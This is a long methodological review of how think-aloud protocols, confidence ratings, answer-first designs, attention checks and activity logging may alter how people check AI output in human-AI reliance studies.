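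There is little evidence on classic thinking aloud in medical imaging. Helle (2017), in *Prospects and Pitfalls in Combining Eye-Tracking Data and Verbal Reports*, knew of only one study designed to test whether it interferes with reading images. In that study, Littlefair and colleagues had seven people look for lung nodules in 30 X-ray images, half of which contained one artificial nodule. Each person did the task once while thinking aloud and once in silence, with a gap between the sessions. They correctly located only about half of the nodules, so speaking could have improved or worsened their accuracy, but it had no measurable effect. People took significantly longer when thinking aloud and gave lower confidence ratings.

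With seven people and 15 nodules each, there were 105 chances to find a nodule in each condition. If these were independent, chance alone could easily shift the difference in detection by 14 percentage points in either direction. So the experiment is consistent with both no effect of thinking aloud and an effect large enough to matter to someone checking AI output. The lower confidence also matters, because many studies of AI use treat confidence as an outcome.

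Another imaging experiment shows how speaking can hide the effect being studied. When an abnormality is added to an X-ray, people tend to report fewer of the others, an effect called satisfaction of search. An earlier eye-tracking experiment had found this effect, but Helle reports that it disappeared when Berbaum and colleagues had people think aloud. Berbaum and colleagues had also asked people to point to where they were looking and name the structures and features they were looking for. Helle suspects that these instructions changed the search.

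The same thing could happen with an AI report. An analyst who finds one false claim in a report of ten claims may feel that the job is done and read the other nine less carefully. If a study asks the analyst to point to each claim and talk about it, the analyst has to keep checking, and the researcher may conclude that finding one error doesn't make people miss others. This is condition-dependent reactivity, since the instruction would affect checking more in reports with several errors than in reports with one. With the images, the effect could have disappeared because people found more abnormalities in the crowded ones or because they found fewer in the others, so its disappearance doesn't necessarily mean that they searched better.

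The two experiments' results also differed on why people missed abnormalities. The eye-tracking data suggested that people had seen them and decided against reporting them, while the spoken reports suggested that people had never recognised them. This matters for AI tools because highlighting a doubtful figure might help someone who would otherwise overlook it, but it does much less for someone who has read it and wrongly judged it plausible.

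*What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of diagnosis, can't isolate the effect of speaking. Physicians in the experimental group thought aloud to a researcher over the telephone, while the control group rated the same kind of evidence online without speaking. The researchers acknowledge that speaking could have influenced the experimental group's ratings, for example by helping physicians remember what they had heard themselves say.

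### Is the extra time extra checking?

The most consistent finding in these experiments is that people take longer when they think aloud, but the extra time is hard to interpret. An analyst who checks a report in ten minutes silently and twelve minutes while thinking aloud may have spent the extra two minutes checking or just talking.

Subtracting speaking time doesn't solve the problem, because people can scroll and read while they speak. MeasuringU's *Does Thinking Aloud Reduce the Evaluator Effect?* found speech in about a third of the task time across 27 think-aloud videos. At that rate, the analyst would speak for four minutes and be silent for eight. But the report needs ten minutes of work, so if the analyst did all of it, they did at least two minutes of it while talking.

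In the code-breaking game without interruptions, people thinking aloud took about 47% longer than the control group over the codes they solved, although this difference fell just short of significance. Their eyes settled on a different point about 2.0 times a second, against 2.1 for the control group. That implies roughly 40% more looks per solved code, so they did not simply stare at one spot while they talked. It is unclear whether they were gathering more evidence or going back over what they had already seen, perhaps because they had lost their place.

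Counting sources can be more informative when people open them one at a time. The imaginary analyst who opened three sources in six minutes alone, and seven in fourteen minutes under observation, spent two minutes per source both times. The extra eight minutes therefore look like extra checking. If the analyst had opened the same three sources in fourteen minutes, the source count would say nothing about where the time went. A recording that lines up speech, screen activity and eye movements could then distinguish the main possibilities:

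| Where the extra time goes | What the recording should show | Likely effect on judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | Pauses filled with speech, with nothing new opened or read | None |
| Further checking | More sources opened, or more looks back and forth between claim and source | Better discrimination, if the sources are informative |
| Finding one's place again | Rereading of the same lines straight after speaking | None, or worse |

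Comparing d′ between a silent group and a think-aloud group would test the last column.

A third group could read every claim aloud without reporting any thoughts. If this group took as long as the think-aloud group and judged the claims no better than the silent group, the time spent speaking could plausibly explain the delay. This comparison is imperfect, though, because reading aloud may itself be a way of checking. One searcher in Choi and Arguello's study wrote that reading aloud "helps me truly check whether I understand" the terms on the page.

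## What do think-aloud studies of AI users ask participants to say?

Researchers who ask people to think aloud while checking AI output usually want to hear their reasons as well as their thoughts. In three of four recent studies of people reviewing AI output, a researcher questioned participants while they worked, which makes the instructions Level 3. Earlier experiments suggest that having to explain can change how people perform. The recent studies are therefore good evidence of how people check AI output, but poor evidence of how often they do it.

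### Four protocols

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers over Zoom. Each spent 30 minutes using a chatbot of their choice for a task from their own research, such as finding papers on a topic. They thought aloud, and the observer asked about their behaviour and the reasons for it when an opportunity arose. Participants knew that the study was about seeking information with chatbots, but learned only afterwards that it focused on verification. Withholding this focus removes one reason to check more than usual, but a participant who has just explained why they opened a reference may still guess that the observer is interested in references.

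The script for *Show me the evidence* includes instructions for the five participants to describe their thought processes and talk through their decisions. It also lists questions for participants who go quiet, including why they checked the evidence and what they based their decision on. In a classic think-aloud protocol, the researcher would only ask them to keep talking. Someone who accepted the AI's verdict without reading anything has no good answer when asked what they based their decision on, and may open the evidence for the next claim so that they have one.

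Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied people reviewing an AI system's plan for a piece of writing and the draft based on that plan. Twelve people voiced their reasoning and decisions while a researcher interviewed them on Microsoft Teams. Voicing reasoning that is already in mind is only Level 1 or 2 verbalization, but interviewers usually ask for more than that during a task.

The mildest instruction is in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In June 2024, sixteen people on Zoom calls used ChatGPT to answer three questions while thinking aloud. They then answered the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to give sources or explain why it might be wrong. The researchers asked interview questions only between rounds and at the end of the session. The first round therefore looks like Level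 1 or 2, but by the start of the second, participants had discussed their view of ChatGPT and seen several ways to challenge it.

| Study | People | What they had to voice | When researchers asked questions | Level | Comment on reactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visani Scozzi and colleagues | 16 | Thoughts during their own research task | During the task and afterwards | 3 | Many decisions not to check stayed invisible |
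| *Show me the evidence* | 5 | Impressions, thoughts and decisions | During the task, especially after silences, and afterwards | 3 | None |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 12 | Reasoning and decisions | During the task and afterwards | 3 | None |
| Kim and colleagues | 16 | Thoughts | Between rounds and afterwards | 1 or 2 in the first round | Thinking aloud may have changed behaviour |

Researchers who want to improve a chatbot's design can sensibly ask participants for their reasons, since people often leave these out when they think aloud. However, a reason that someone works out only when asked may be wrong, and may affect what they do next.

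Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had four undergraduates think aloud while using an interface that showed how closely their text matched the AI's suggestions. The sessions suggested that this display made the writers more aware of what they were reusing, but thinking aloud could have had the same effect, even if they only voiced their thoughts. The 47 people in the earlier main experiment wrote without the display, and the researchers had made sure that the AI suggestions contained no errors. Comparing the two studies therefore cannot show whether thinking aloud helps people reject wrong suggestions.

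### When the tool being tested also asks for reasons

Ghosh and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions, which are interface steps that make people think before they can continue. One prompt asked participants what the AI had assumed in a step of its plan. Another asked them to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. Participants in the control condition only clicked "Proceed".

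All twelve interviewees tried all three versions. Thinking aloud to an interviewer already encourages people to examine a plan, even when the interface doesn't prompt them to, so the interviews may have understated how much the prompts change a review. This would be condition-dependent reactivity, because thinking aloud would increase scrutiny more in the control condition than in the conditions with prompts.

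Participants also reviewed the same two main tasks under each version, and one task contained a planted error, so anyone who found it the first time could remember it the next. The interviews are more useful for showing where the prompts directed people's attention. For example, one participant skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. The question about assumptions led this person to return to the plan, where they noticed that the AI seemed to assume access to information it didn't have.

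In the accompanying online experiment, 214 people each used one version of the interface without an interviewer. Those asked about assumptions accepted flawed output less often than those asked what would happen if a step failed, but neither group differed reliably from the control group. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict this. In that analysis, accuracy was 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for the control group and 58% for the group asked about failure. It also reverses which tasks people found harder, so the researchers may have accidentally swapped the codes for right and wrong judgments. Until someone resolves this, the silent experiment has no firm result to compare with the interviews.

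### The same research team, with and without thinking aloud

Kim and colleagues followed their think-aloud sessions with an online experiment, which offers the best comparison among these studies. The 308 participants silently answered eight questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers in advance and made half of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

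| Measure (Kim and colleagues) | Thinking aloud | Online, in silence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 4 of 13 (31%) | 23% |
| Correct answers rejected | 1 of 34 (3%) | 25% |
| Sources opened, when available | 64% | 26% |

The first two rows use the first think-aloud round and average the online results over the four kinds of answer. The last row combines both think-aloud rounds.

The catch rates in the top row are similar, but 13 wrong answers are too few to show that the true rates are close. Even if each answer were independent, the true catch rate for people thinking aloud could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 58%.

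The false alarm rates in the second row differ widely. With the usual correction for small numbers, d′ is about 1.3 for people thinking aloud and about zero for the online group, which means the online participants could not tell Theta's correct answers from its wrong ones.

Thinking aloud is probably not the main reason for the difference. For the online experiment, the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, and participants apparently found Theta's wrong answers more plausible than its correct ones. Think-aloud participants answered different questions and could keep questioning ChatGPT, which sometimes changed its answer, while online participants saw a single fixed response.

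Kim and colleagues mention the gap in opening sources when they warn that thinking aloud can change behaviour. It may well have done so here, but the two percentages measure different things. ChatGPT usually gave think-aloud participants sources only when they asked, and someone who has just asked for a source is likely to open it. In the second round, the researchers had suggested asking. Across both rounds, participants had sources in 47 of their 95 attempts at a question and opened them in 30. That is 32% of all attempts, much closer to the online figure of 26%. This comparison isn't quite fair either, because the online participants counted in the 26% were given links without having to ask.

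The two studies agree more closely on what happens after people open a source. When ChatGPT was wrong and people thinking aloud checked its sources, they reached the correct answer seven times and still agreed with ChatGPT four times. In the online study, people who opened a source for a wrong answer were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them. This pattern could hold even if thinking aloud made people open many more sources than usual.

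Both studies also found that contradictions can make people suspicious. One person thinking aloud noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, and asked three more rounds of questions before reaching the right answer. In the online experiment, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that put the share at about half. Participants rejected 30% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 17% of those with consistent ones.

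So online participants still accepted 70% of the answers that contradicted themselves. Speech alone gives a poor estimate of that figure, because participants don't mention contradictions they overlook. The researcher would have to list the contradictions shown on screen and count how many the participant missed.

### Why similar results don't rule out reactivity

Two studies can report the same catch rate even if thinking aloud has a large effect. For example, if people working silently catch 25% of errors in a hard task and 40% in an easy one, and thinking aloud adds 15 percentage points, a think-aloud study of the hard task and a silent study of the easy one would both report 40%. Researchers comparing the two studies might wrongly conclude that thinking aloud makes no difference.

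Differences between studies are just as hard to interpret. In the silent experiment for *Show me the evidence*, 64% of the 208 participants opened both evidence documents for every claim. In Kim and colleagues' online experiment, only 15% of participants opened at least one source every time they had the chance, and 61% never opened any. Nobody was thinking aloud in either experiment, but participants in the first could open the evidence inside the task window, while those in the second had to follow links to other websites. Page layout may explain part of the gap. If so, it could also explain much of the difference between a think-aloud study and a silent one.

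The studies in a pair are also not independent, because researchers use the think-aloud sessions to design the experiment. In the first three sessions for *Show me the evidence*, participants had to decide whether each claim was true or false, and they often read the evidence while ignoring the AI's verdict and explanation. In response, the researchers had participants choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, and limited them to five minutes per claim. The next two think-aloud participants paid more attention to the AI. If the researcher's questions had encouraged the earlier participants to read the evidence, the new design was partly a response to those questions.

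Still, participants in the later silent experiment also relied heavily on the evidence, so the questions can't be the only reason people read it. But the silent participants were prompted too, because after each claim they had to select which kinds of information they had used, and evidence was one of the options.

The experiment also doesn't measure rejection as the first think-aloud sessions could have. Participants used 73% of the AI's correct predictions and 36% of its wrong ones. For the rest, they chose to do more research, which could mean they had spotted an error or were just unsure.

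### What these studies can show about checking

Think-aloud studies are good at revealing the strategies people know. In a study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues, one participant tried to verify a mention of "mind perception theory" in a summary of a paper by searching the paper for the whole phrase. That found nothing, so the participant removed the word "theory" and found the passage. Others looked up an author's publications, asked another chatbot the same question or tested a calculation in a programming environment. Being watched may have prompted some of these checks, but the participants still had to know how to do them.

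A strategy's absence is much weaker evidence. If one researcher in ten uses a particular strategy, there is about a 19% chance that none of 16 participants would use it, even if everyone had the opportunity. Only two of the 16 participants used Gemini, and neither tried its double-check feature.

These studies can also suggest why people check or don't check. One participant noticed that a summary named the wrong version of GPT-4, but let it pass because it didn't affect the point. The same person did check where a dataset came from, because understanding the dataset was the purpose of the task. Screen recordings alone would not have revealed these reasons. Both are plausible, but they are better treated as hypotheses than as established causes, especially when a participant gives a reason only when asked.

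The studies are much weaker evidence of how often people check. Visani Scozzi and colleagues had participants propose tasks in advance and screened the tasks for opportunities to verify something. They excluded programming, translation and creative writing. These choices make sense if the aim is to observe checking, but the number of checks per session would be a poor guide to an ordinary week of using chatbots.

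The researchers also acknowledge that they could not see most quick decisions not to verify. An analyst who reads ten claims and accepts nine without questioning them may speak only about the tenth. The transcript would then contain one careful check and nothing about the other nine claims.

Six of the 16 researchers put off verifying information until they needed it for their own work, such as a thesis or a paper. A 30-minute recording of the session can't show whether they ever checked it.

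## Do questions asked during the task change how people treat AI advice?

People who give their own answer before they see an AI's advice seem less easily misled when the advice is wrong. Asking people to rate their confidence has improved performance in some experiments, worsened it in others and often made no difference. The effect seems to depend on who gives the rating, when they give it and how the question is worded. Most of these experiments did not involve AI.

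### Confidence ratings on reasoning tests

Many studies of AI advice ask people after every item how confident they are. The rating can't change the answer it follows, but people who expect to rate every answer may work differently on the next item.

Double and Birney (2019) review an experiment in which students solved Raven's matrices. Those who rated their confidence after each puzzle did better than those who gave no ratings, and were no slower. When older adults took the same test, giving ratings improved the performance of self-confident people and worsened that of unconfident ones. This pattern held after the researchers adjusted for reasoning ability, so ratings did not simply help the more able people.

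The word "confident" may cause much of this. In a later experiment, some people rated how confident they were that two squares had the same colour, which had nothing to do with the puzzles. These ratings still helped or harmed puzzle performance depending on people's self-confidence, but the effect disappeared when the question left out the word "confident". In a second experiment, replacing the word with "likely" weakened the effect. A researcher studying AI use could therefore ask how likely a claim is to be correct, though this wording could still affect checking by reminding people that the claim may be wrong.

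Other studies in the review found no benefit. Ratings did not affect answers to general knowledge questions. Industry managers in a study with ratings did worse on Raven's matrices than other managers in a study without them, although they did better on the easy puzzles. Both results come from comparing separate experiments, so they are weak evidence.

In the largest test, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2024, *Do Confidence Ratings Reactively Modify Children's Academic Assessment Performance?*) followed 795 children at a Chinese elementary school from the fourth grade, testing them every six months. From the second of six rounds onward, children in six randomly chosen classes rated their confidence after every question, while the other twelve classes only answered the questions. Average scores in the two groups differed by less than one point out of 100 in both Chinese and mathematics. The data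 were about nine times as likely if ratings had no effect as if they had one. Children's confidence in their own schoolwork made no difference either.

Assigning whole classes made the study less precise than assigning its 795 children individually would have, but the two groups had similar scores before the ratings began. The study is good evidence that confidence ratings don't always change performance. However, school tests already make children think about how well they are doing, so a rating may add little. Someone reading an AI report at work may not be thinking about their own performance, so a rating could affect them more.

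### Rating confidence during or after a decision

Rating confidence can also interfere with a decision when people have to do both at once. In *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, Double and Birney (2024) showed students two squares of dots for 160 milliseconds and asked which had more. Students chose "left" or "right" in some blocks of trials, and "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" or "definitely right" in others.

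The combined question lowered accuracy from 79% to 71% in the second experiment, but a separate rating after the answer had no measurable effect. In the third experiment, some students had to wait 4.5 seconds for the options to appear, which gave them time to decide first. The combined question did not make these students less accurate, so having four options instead of two can't explain the drop in accuracy.

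A study that asks people to label an AI's claims "definitely false", "probably false" and so on also collects a decision and a confidence rating together. The harm may be smaller there because the claim stays on the screen while the person thinks, whereas the dots had already disappeared.

In another experiment with simple images, rating confidence after each answer improved accuracy in healthy people. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diminished reactivity effect of confidence rating on perceptual decision-making in depression*, had people judge which of two colours covered more of a rectangle. After each decision, participants pressed a number key, either to rate their confidence or to enter a number the computer had picked at random. Both conditions required an extra key press, but only the first required people to think about their confidence. Ratings raised accuracy by about three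 percentage points among 97 healthy participants but had no significant effect on accuracy among 94 patients with depression. Both groups took slightly longer to decide when they rated their confidence.

| Study | Participants and task | When they rated confidence | Score without ratings | Score with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double and Birney (2024) | Students comparing dots | With the answer | 79.2% | 71.3% |
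| Double and Birney (2024) | Students comparing dots | After the answer | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Healthy participants comparing colours | After the answer | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Patients with depression comparing colours | After the answer | 71.1% | 72.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Children taking Chinese tests | After the answer | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Children taking mathematics tests | After the answer | 45.0 | 44.1 |

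The time available to look may explain why later ratings helped with the colours but not with the dots. The coloured rectangle stayed on the screen for up to four seconds or until the participant answered, so people who hesitated could look at it for longer, whereas hesitating over the dots did not help them. An AI report is more like the rectangle, because a cautious reader can reread it and open the sources. Confidence ratings might therefore increase checking, but that is a large extrapolation from a task in which people looked at colours for little more than a second.

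### Caution and self-doubt

These results have two main explanations, which make different predictions about checking. One is that ratings make people more cautious. Zhang and colleagues fitted a model in which evidence gradually accumulates until it reaches a threshold and the person decides. Ratings raised the threshold in both groups, so people waited for more evidence before deciding. If ratings work the same way when people check AI output, people should open more sources, and those with access to good evidence should judge claims more accurately.

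Double and Birney favour the explanation that a rating directs attention to particular cues. These can come from doing the task, such as how quickly an answer came to mind, or from beliefs people already hold, such as "I'm good at puzzles". In one of their experiments, people who had rated their confidence throughout a reasoning test were worse at estimating their overall score afterwards, and their estimates were closer to the predictions they had made before starting. They seem to have paid more attention to their beliefs about themselves and less to how the test was going.

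If this happens with AI advice, the effect should differ from person to person. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue that overconfident people may dismiss correct AI advice, while underconfident people may accept wrong advice. A question that makes people think about their own ability could strengthen both tendencies. The average catch rate might then stay the same while confident people reject more claims and unconfident people reject fewer.

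Ma and colleagues also tested exercises meant to bring people's confidence into line with their accuracy, such as considering why their answer might be wrong. The exercises made people less likely to reject correct AI advice but no less likely to accept wrong advice. This suggests that self-confidence affects how people use AI advice, but it doesn't show that asking people to rate their confidence has the same effect as these exercises.

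The format of a rating can also direct attention. In *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, 50 family physicians weighed symptoms that gave equal support to two possible diagnoses. Half rated each symptom on a single scale from one diagnosis to the other, and the rest rated its support for each diagnosis separately. The two groups were equally likely to speak in favour of the diagnosis they thought more likely, but they differed in how often they spoke against the other one. Researchers studying AI advice can similarly ask people to place themselves on a scale from "my answer" to "the AI's answer" or to rate each answer separately.

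### Why studies of reliance ask for a first answer

Most experiments on reliance also ask people to answer both before and after they see the AI's advice. Researchers call this the judge-advisor system. Without the first answer, they can't tell whether someone who agrees with the AI changed their mind or would have given the same answer anyway.

An experiment on planning meals for people with diabetes shows how much difference this makes. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 participants each answered 20 questions, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The table sorts their 2,160 pairs of answers.

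| First answer | AI's suggestion | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1,131 | 62 |
| Wrong | Right | 200 | 281 |
| Right | Wrong | 109 | 94 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 19 | 264 |

After a wrong suggestion, participants gave a wrong final answer 74% of the time. They had already been wrong in 264 of the 358 cases, so the suggestion could have turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 94. A researcher who saw only the final answers might blame the AI for all of the errors.

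Two increasingly common measures of reliance depend on these changes. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after receiving right advice (here 200 of 481, or 42%). Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep after receiving wrong advice (here 109 of 203, or 54%). Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the first measure and nine used the second.

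Researchers can measure the AI's average effect without asking people for a first answer by randomly assigning some of them to work without AI and comparing the groups' final answers. This shows how much harm wrong advice does overall, but not which people changed their minds.

### Advice before and after a first answer

Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's advice is a problem because it may change how they respond to the advice. People who see the advice first may treat it as a starting point and adjust it too little, which is called anchoring. If they have already worked on the problem, they can compare the advice with their own answer and will notice if the two disagree.

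In an early test by Green and Chen (2019), people predicted whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's first or never saw it.

Other researchers then tested whether having people answer before they see the AI's suggestion reduces overreliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied cognitive forcing, the approach behind the prompts in Ghosh and colleagues' study of AI plans. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation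 immediately. Those in the cognitive forcing conditions answered first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion or had to click to see it.

When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion right away chose the suggested ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with cognitive forcing. The first group found the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for the second. People who worked without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so cognitive forcing removed only part of the harm.

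These figures combine all three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the benefit comes from giving an answer and how much from having time to think. If a 30-second wait works as well as giving an answer first, committing to an answer may not be the main source of the benefit.

Cognitive forcing also hardly changed overall accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without. Since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, those averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. That drop could easily be chance, but it is also what one would expect if some participants had become more willing to reject advice, right or wrong.

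Agudo and colleagues tested the order of the steps more directly. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony about three criminal cases. Half judged whether each defendant was guilty before confirming or changing an AI's assessment, and the other half did these steps in the reverse order. The AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. Across this experiment and a second one, wrong advice made people's judgments less accurate, especially when they saw it before judging the case themselves. Each person in the first experiment saw only one wrong assessment, so that experiment can't show whether people would have learned to distrust the AI.

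The newest of these experiments found a large benefit from inviting people to answer alone first, but we can learn little from it about checking. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two well-known brain teasers, with three ready-made questions they could put to ChatGPT. People who could consult ChatGPT immediately got 49% of the answers right. Those who were first invited to answer alone got 38% right before using ChatGPT and 67% after they could use it. People without any help got 33%.

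ChatGPT's responses were always correct, so anyone who followed them would do well without checking anything. People who had answered first also asked ChatGPT about twice as many questions (1.3 against 0.6 on average), so they may have done better because they used it more rather than because they judged its advice better. The researchers also removed 17 people whose reports of using ChatGPT didn't match their recorded use and three who failed an attention check, which may have made the groups less comparable. This left 41 and 39 people in the two groups with ChatGPT and 50 in the group without it.

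### A measure in one study and a treatment in another

Experiments on cognitive forcing test the effect of having people give their own answer before they see the AI's advice. Most reliance studies also collect a first answer, but only as part of measuring reliance. If answering first does make people harder to mislead, those studies will underestimate how often people follow wrong advice when it appears straight away.

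Official decisions often start with a computer's assessment. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials confirm or change its assessment without first recording their own judgment, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people predicted reoffending before seeing a computer's prediction, and they seldom changed their answers afterwards. Answering first may have contributed to that reluctance, but the participants also knew that the computer was right only 68% of the time.

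Asking people for their own answer before they see the advice can also hide the effect of a new design. Suppose showing the advice after a 30-second delay cuts acceptance of wrong advice from 64% to 48% among people who haven't answered first. If everyone in the study answers first, acceptance may be close to 48% even without the delay. The researcher would then conclude that the delay does nothing, although it might help people who don't normally answer first.

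This procedure is also hard to apply to much of what people ask AI to do. A doctor can make a diagnosis before seeing an AI's, but the imaginary analyst asked for a company report because they didn't know what would be in it. A researcher could ask the analyst to guess the company's revenue before reading the report. That would probably make a wildly wrong figure easier to notice, but it wouldn't help with a claim the analyst had no expectations about.

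### Attention checks and questions about accuracy

Online studies often include attention checks to identify people who aren't reading properly. One common kind hides an instruction in a block of text, such as to ignore the question below it. In *It's a Trap!* (2015), Hauser and Schwarz found that people who completed one of these checks before a reasoning test did better than people who completed it afterwards. They seem to have learned from the check that questions in the study might be tricky. Someone who has just completed one may also read an AI's answer more suspiciously than usual.

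Other checks make people study the advice itself. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a prediction about a person and rated their confidence. They then read an AI's prediction and explanation, and had to select the features that the explanation had highlighted. This ensures that participants read the explanation, which many might otherwise skip. Reading it could help them find a flaw or make them more likely to accept a persuasive mistake.

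The study also compared advice from one AI with advice from several. Participants with several AIs had to complete a check for each one, so they got more practice at reading explanations closely as well as more advice. Any difference in how they treated the advice could have come partly from the extra checks.

Questions about accuracy can have a similar effect. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), Pennycook and colleagues asked some participants to judge the accuracy of a single news headline before deciding which other headlines they would share. These participants favoured true headlines over false ones more strongly than those who weren't asked. The experiment measured what people would share, so it doesn't show that the question made anyone better at spotting errors. Still, the result makes it more plausible that asking about each of an AI's ten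 claims would increase checking.

### Rating confidence and trust while working with AI

The best test of a rating question would randomly assign some people to answer it while they use AI and others to do the same work without the question. Chen and colleagues' study comes fairly close. Participants answered each question alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then a third time with one of six kinds of support. For one group of 18 people, the support was entering their own confidence. Their engagement rose significantly compared with working alone, but their accuracy did not.

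That result is hard to attribute to the rating. The researchers compared each group with its own earlier answers, and by the third attempt everyone had had more time to think. Engagement also rose in a group that read text explanations and in one that saw a chart of past performance. With only 18 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect on accuracy.

Trust ratings can also cause a problem when people give them immediately after learning whether the AI was right. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants answer a question, see the AI's advice and give a final answer. They then find out whether they and the AI were correct, and rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the AI has just made a mistake, the rating requires them to decide how much it matters, when they might otherwise have given it little thought.

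Asking people to rate their trust during a task might make them react more strongly to each AI error and base their reliance on the next answer more closely on their stated trust than they otherwise would. A study in which everyone gives ratings can show that trust and reliance move together, but not whether asking the question strengthened that connection.

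## Does recording each step change how people check?

Recording seems to change checking most when it gives people something extra to do. When people had to type a correction to reject an AI's figure, they rejected fewer figures, both correct and incorrect. Logs that run in the background have shown little effect so far, though the evidence is limited. But people who know that an eye tracker or camera is recording them sometimes look at different things.

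Suppose an analyst checks a ten-claim report in a web browser. A log of clicks and keystrokes requires no extra work from the analyst, who can react to it only if they know or suspect it exists. But a form with a box to tick for every source opened adds a small task to each check, even if nobody ever reads the form.

Whether counting clicks changes the task depends on whether people would normally have to click to see the evidence. Chatbots often put their sources behind links, so counting how often people follow them adds nothing to the task. But if a researcher hides normally visible evidence behind a button in order to count clicks, checking becomes harder.

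### When rejecting an AI's answer takes more work

The best evidence on added actions comes from the experiment by Beck and colleagues, because its task was a form of checking AI output. Each of the 2,784 crowdworkers saw ten tables from company reports. Above each table was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which they had to mark as correct or incorrect. Some crowdworkers, chosen at random, also had to type the correct value whenever they marked a statement as incorrect.

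The researchers wrote the AI's statements themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four with wrong statements and three with right ones. They used the first three to test whether early mistakes by the AI would make people more suspicious later, and found that the mistakes did not.

People who had to type the correct value made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct statements. Before adjustment, their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028). In a regression that adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent on the task, they still made fewer corrections and rejected fewer correct statements, but there was no reliable difference in accuracy.

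The regression may not give the better estimate. Random assignment had already made the groups comparable, and typing corrections may affect how long people spend on the task, so adjusting for time could remove part of the effect. Accuracy did not fall in either analysis.

Since four of the seven statements were wrong and three were right, the change in accuracy depends on the two rates as follows:

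change in accuracy = (3 × fall in false alarm rate − 4 × fall in catch rate) / 7

For example, if the catch rate fell by three percentage points, the false alarm rate must have fallen by four points for accuracy to stay the same, or by almost nine for accuracy to rise by two. Either way, the main change seems to be in c, the readiness to reject, with little sign that people became worse at telling wrong statements from right ones.

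In the abstract of the published article, Beck and colleagues report that people made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but they leave out the fall in false alarms. Someone who read only the abstract would probably conclude that the requirement made people worse reviewers. Whether it did depends on what they are reviewing. Suppose ten of 100 statements are wrong. If the catch rate fell by three percentage points and the false alarm rate by four, reviewers would miss 0.3 more errors on average and wrongly reject 3.6 fewer correct statements. That is an improvement for routine data entry but possibly not for drug doses.

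Beck and colleagues suggest that people were saving themselves work. That may be right, but looking for the correct value is also a way of checking. Someone about to reject a statement has to find a better figure in the table, and may discover along the way that the AI was right. This would reduce false alarms even if people weren't avoiding work. It could also explain some of the missed errors, if people sensed that a figure was wrong but gave up when they couldn't find the right one.

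Comparing types of error could help separate these explanations. Overall, people caught 82% of figures with a typo, such as two mixed-up digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. If people accept wrong figures because they can't find the right ones, the typing requirement should lower the catch rate most for that last group. If they simply dislike typing, it should lower the rate about as much for the easy errors.

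Where the extra work is a problem, Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the statements and another correct those the first group flags. A researcher who needs the correct values could also ask people for the figure every time, whether they accept or reject the AI's version. Rejecting would then be no more work than accepting, but the task would take longer and involve more checking than people normally do.

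The experiment had only ten tables, and people may find typing a figure more annoying after fifty. Participants were also paid by the task on a crowdwork site, so working faster raised their hourly pay. An accountant who has to sign the result might not take the same shortcuts.

Beck and colleagues also logged how long people spent on each screen, which required nothing from participants. People spent an average of 55 seconds both on statements they judged correctly and on those they got wrong. This kind of log may not change how people behave, but it may also give researchers very little information about how well people check.

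### Information that people have to open

Psychologists who study decisions have long deliberately made participants take extra actions. On an information board, facts about each option are hidden in a grid of closed boxes. In Mouselab, a computerised version, people open a box with the mouse to read it, and the program records which boxes they open, in what order and for how long. Someone choosing an apartment might open the box for the first apartment's rent, then the second's, then the size of each.

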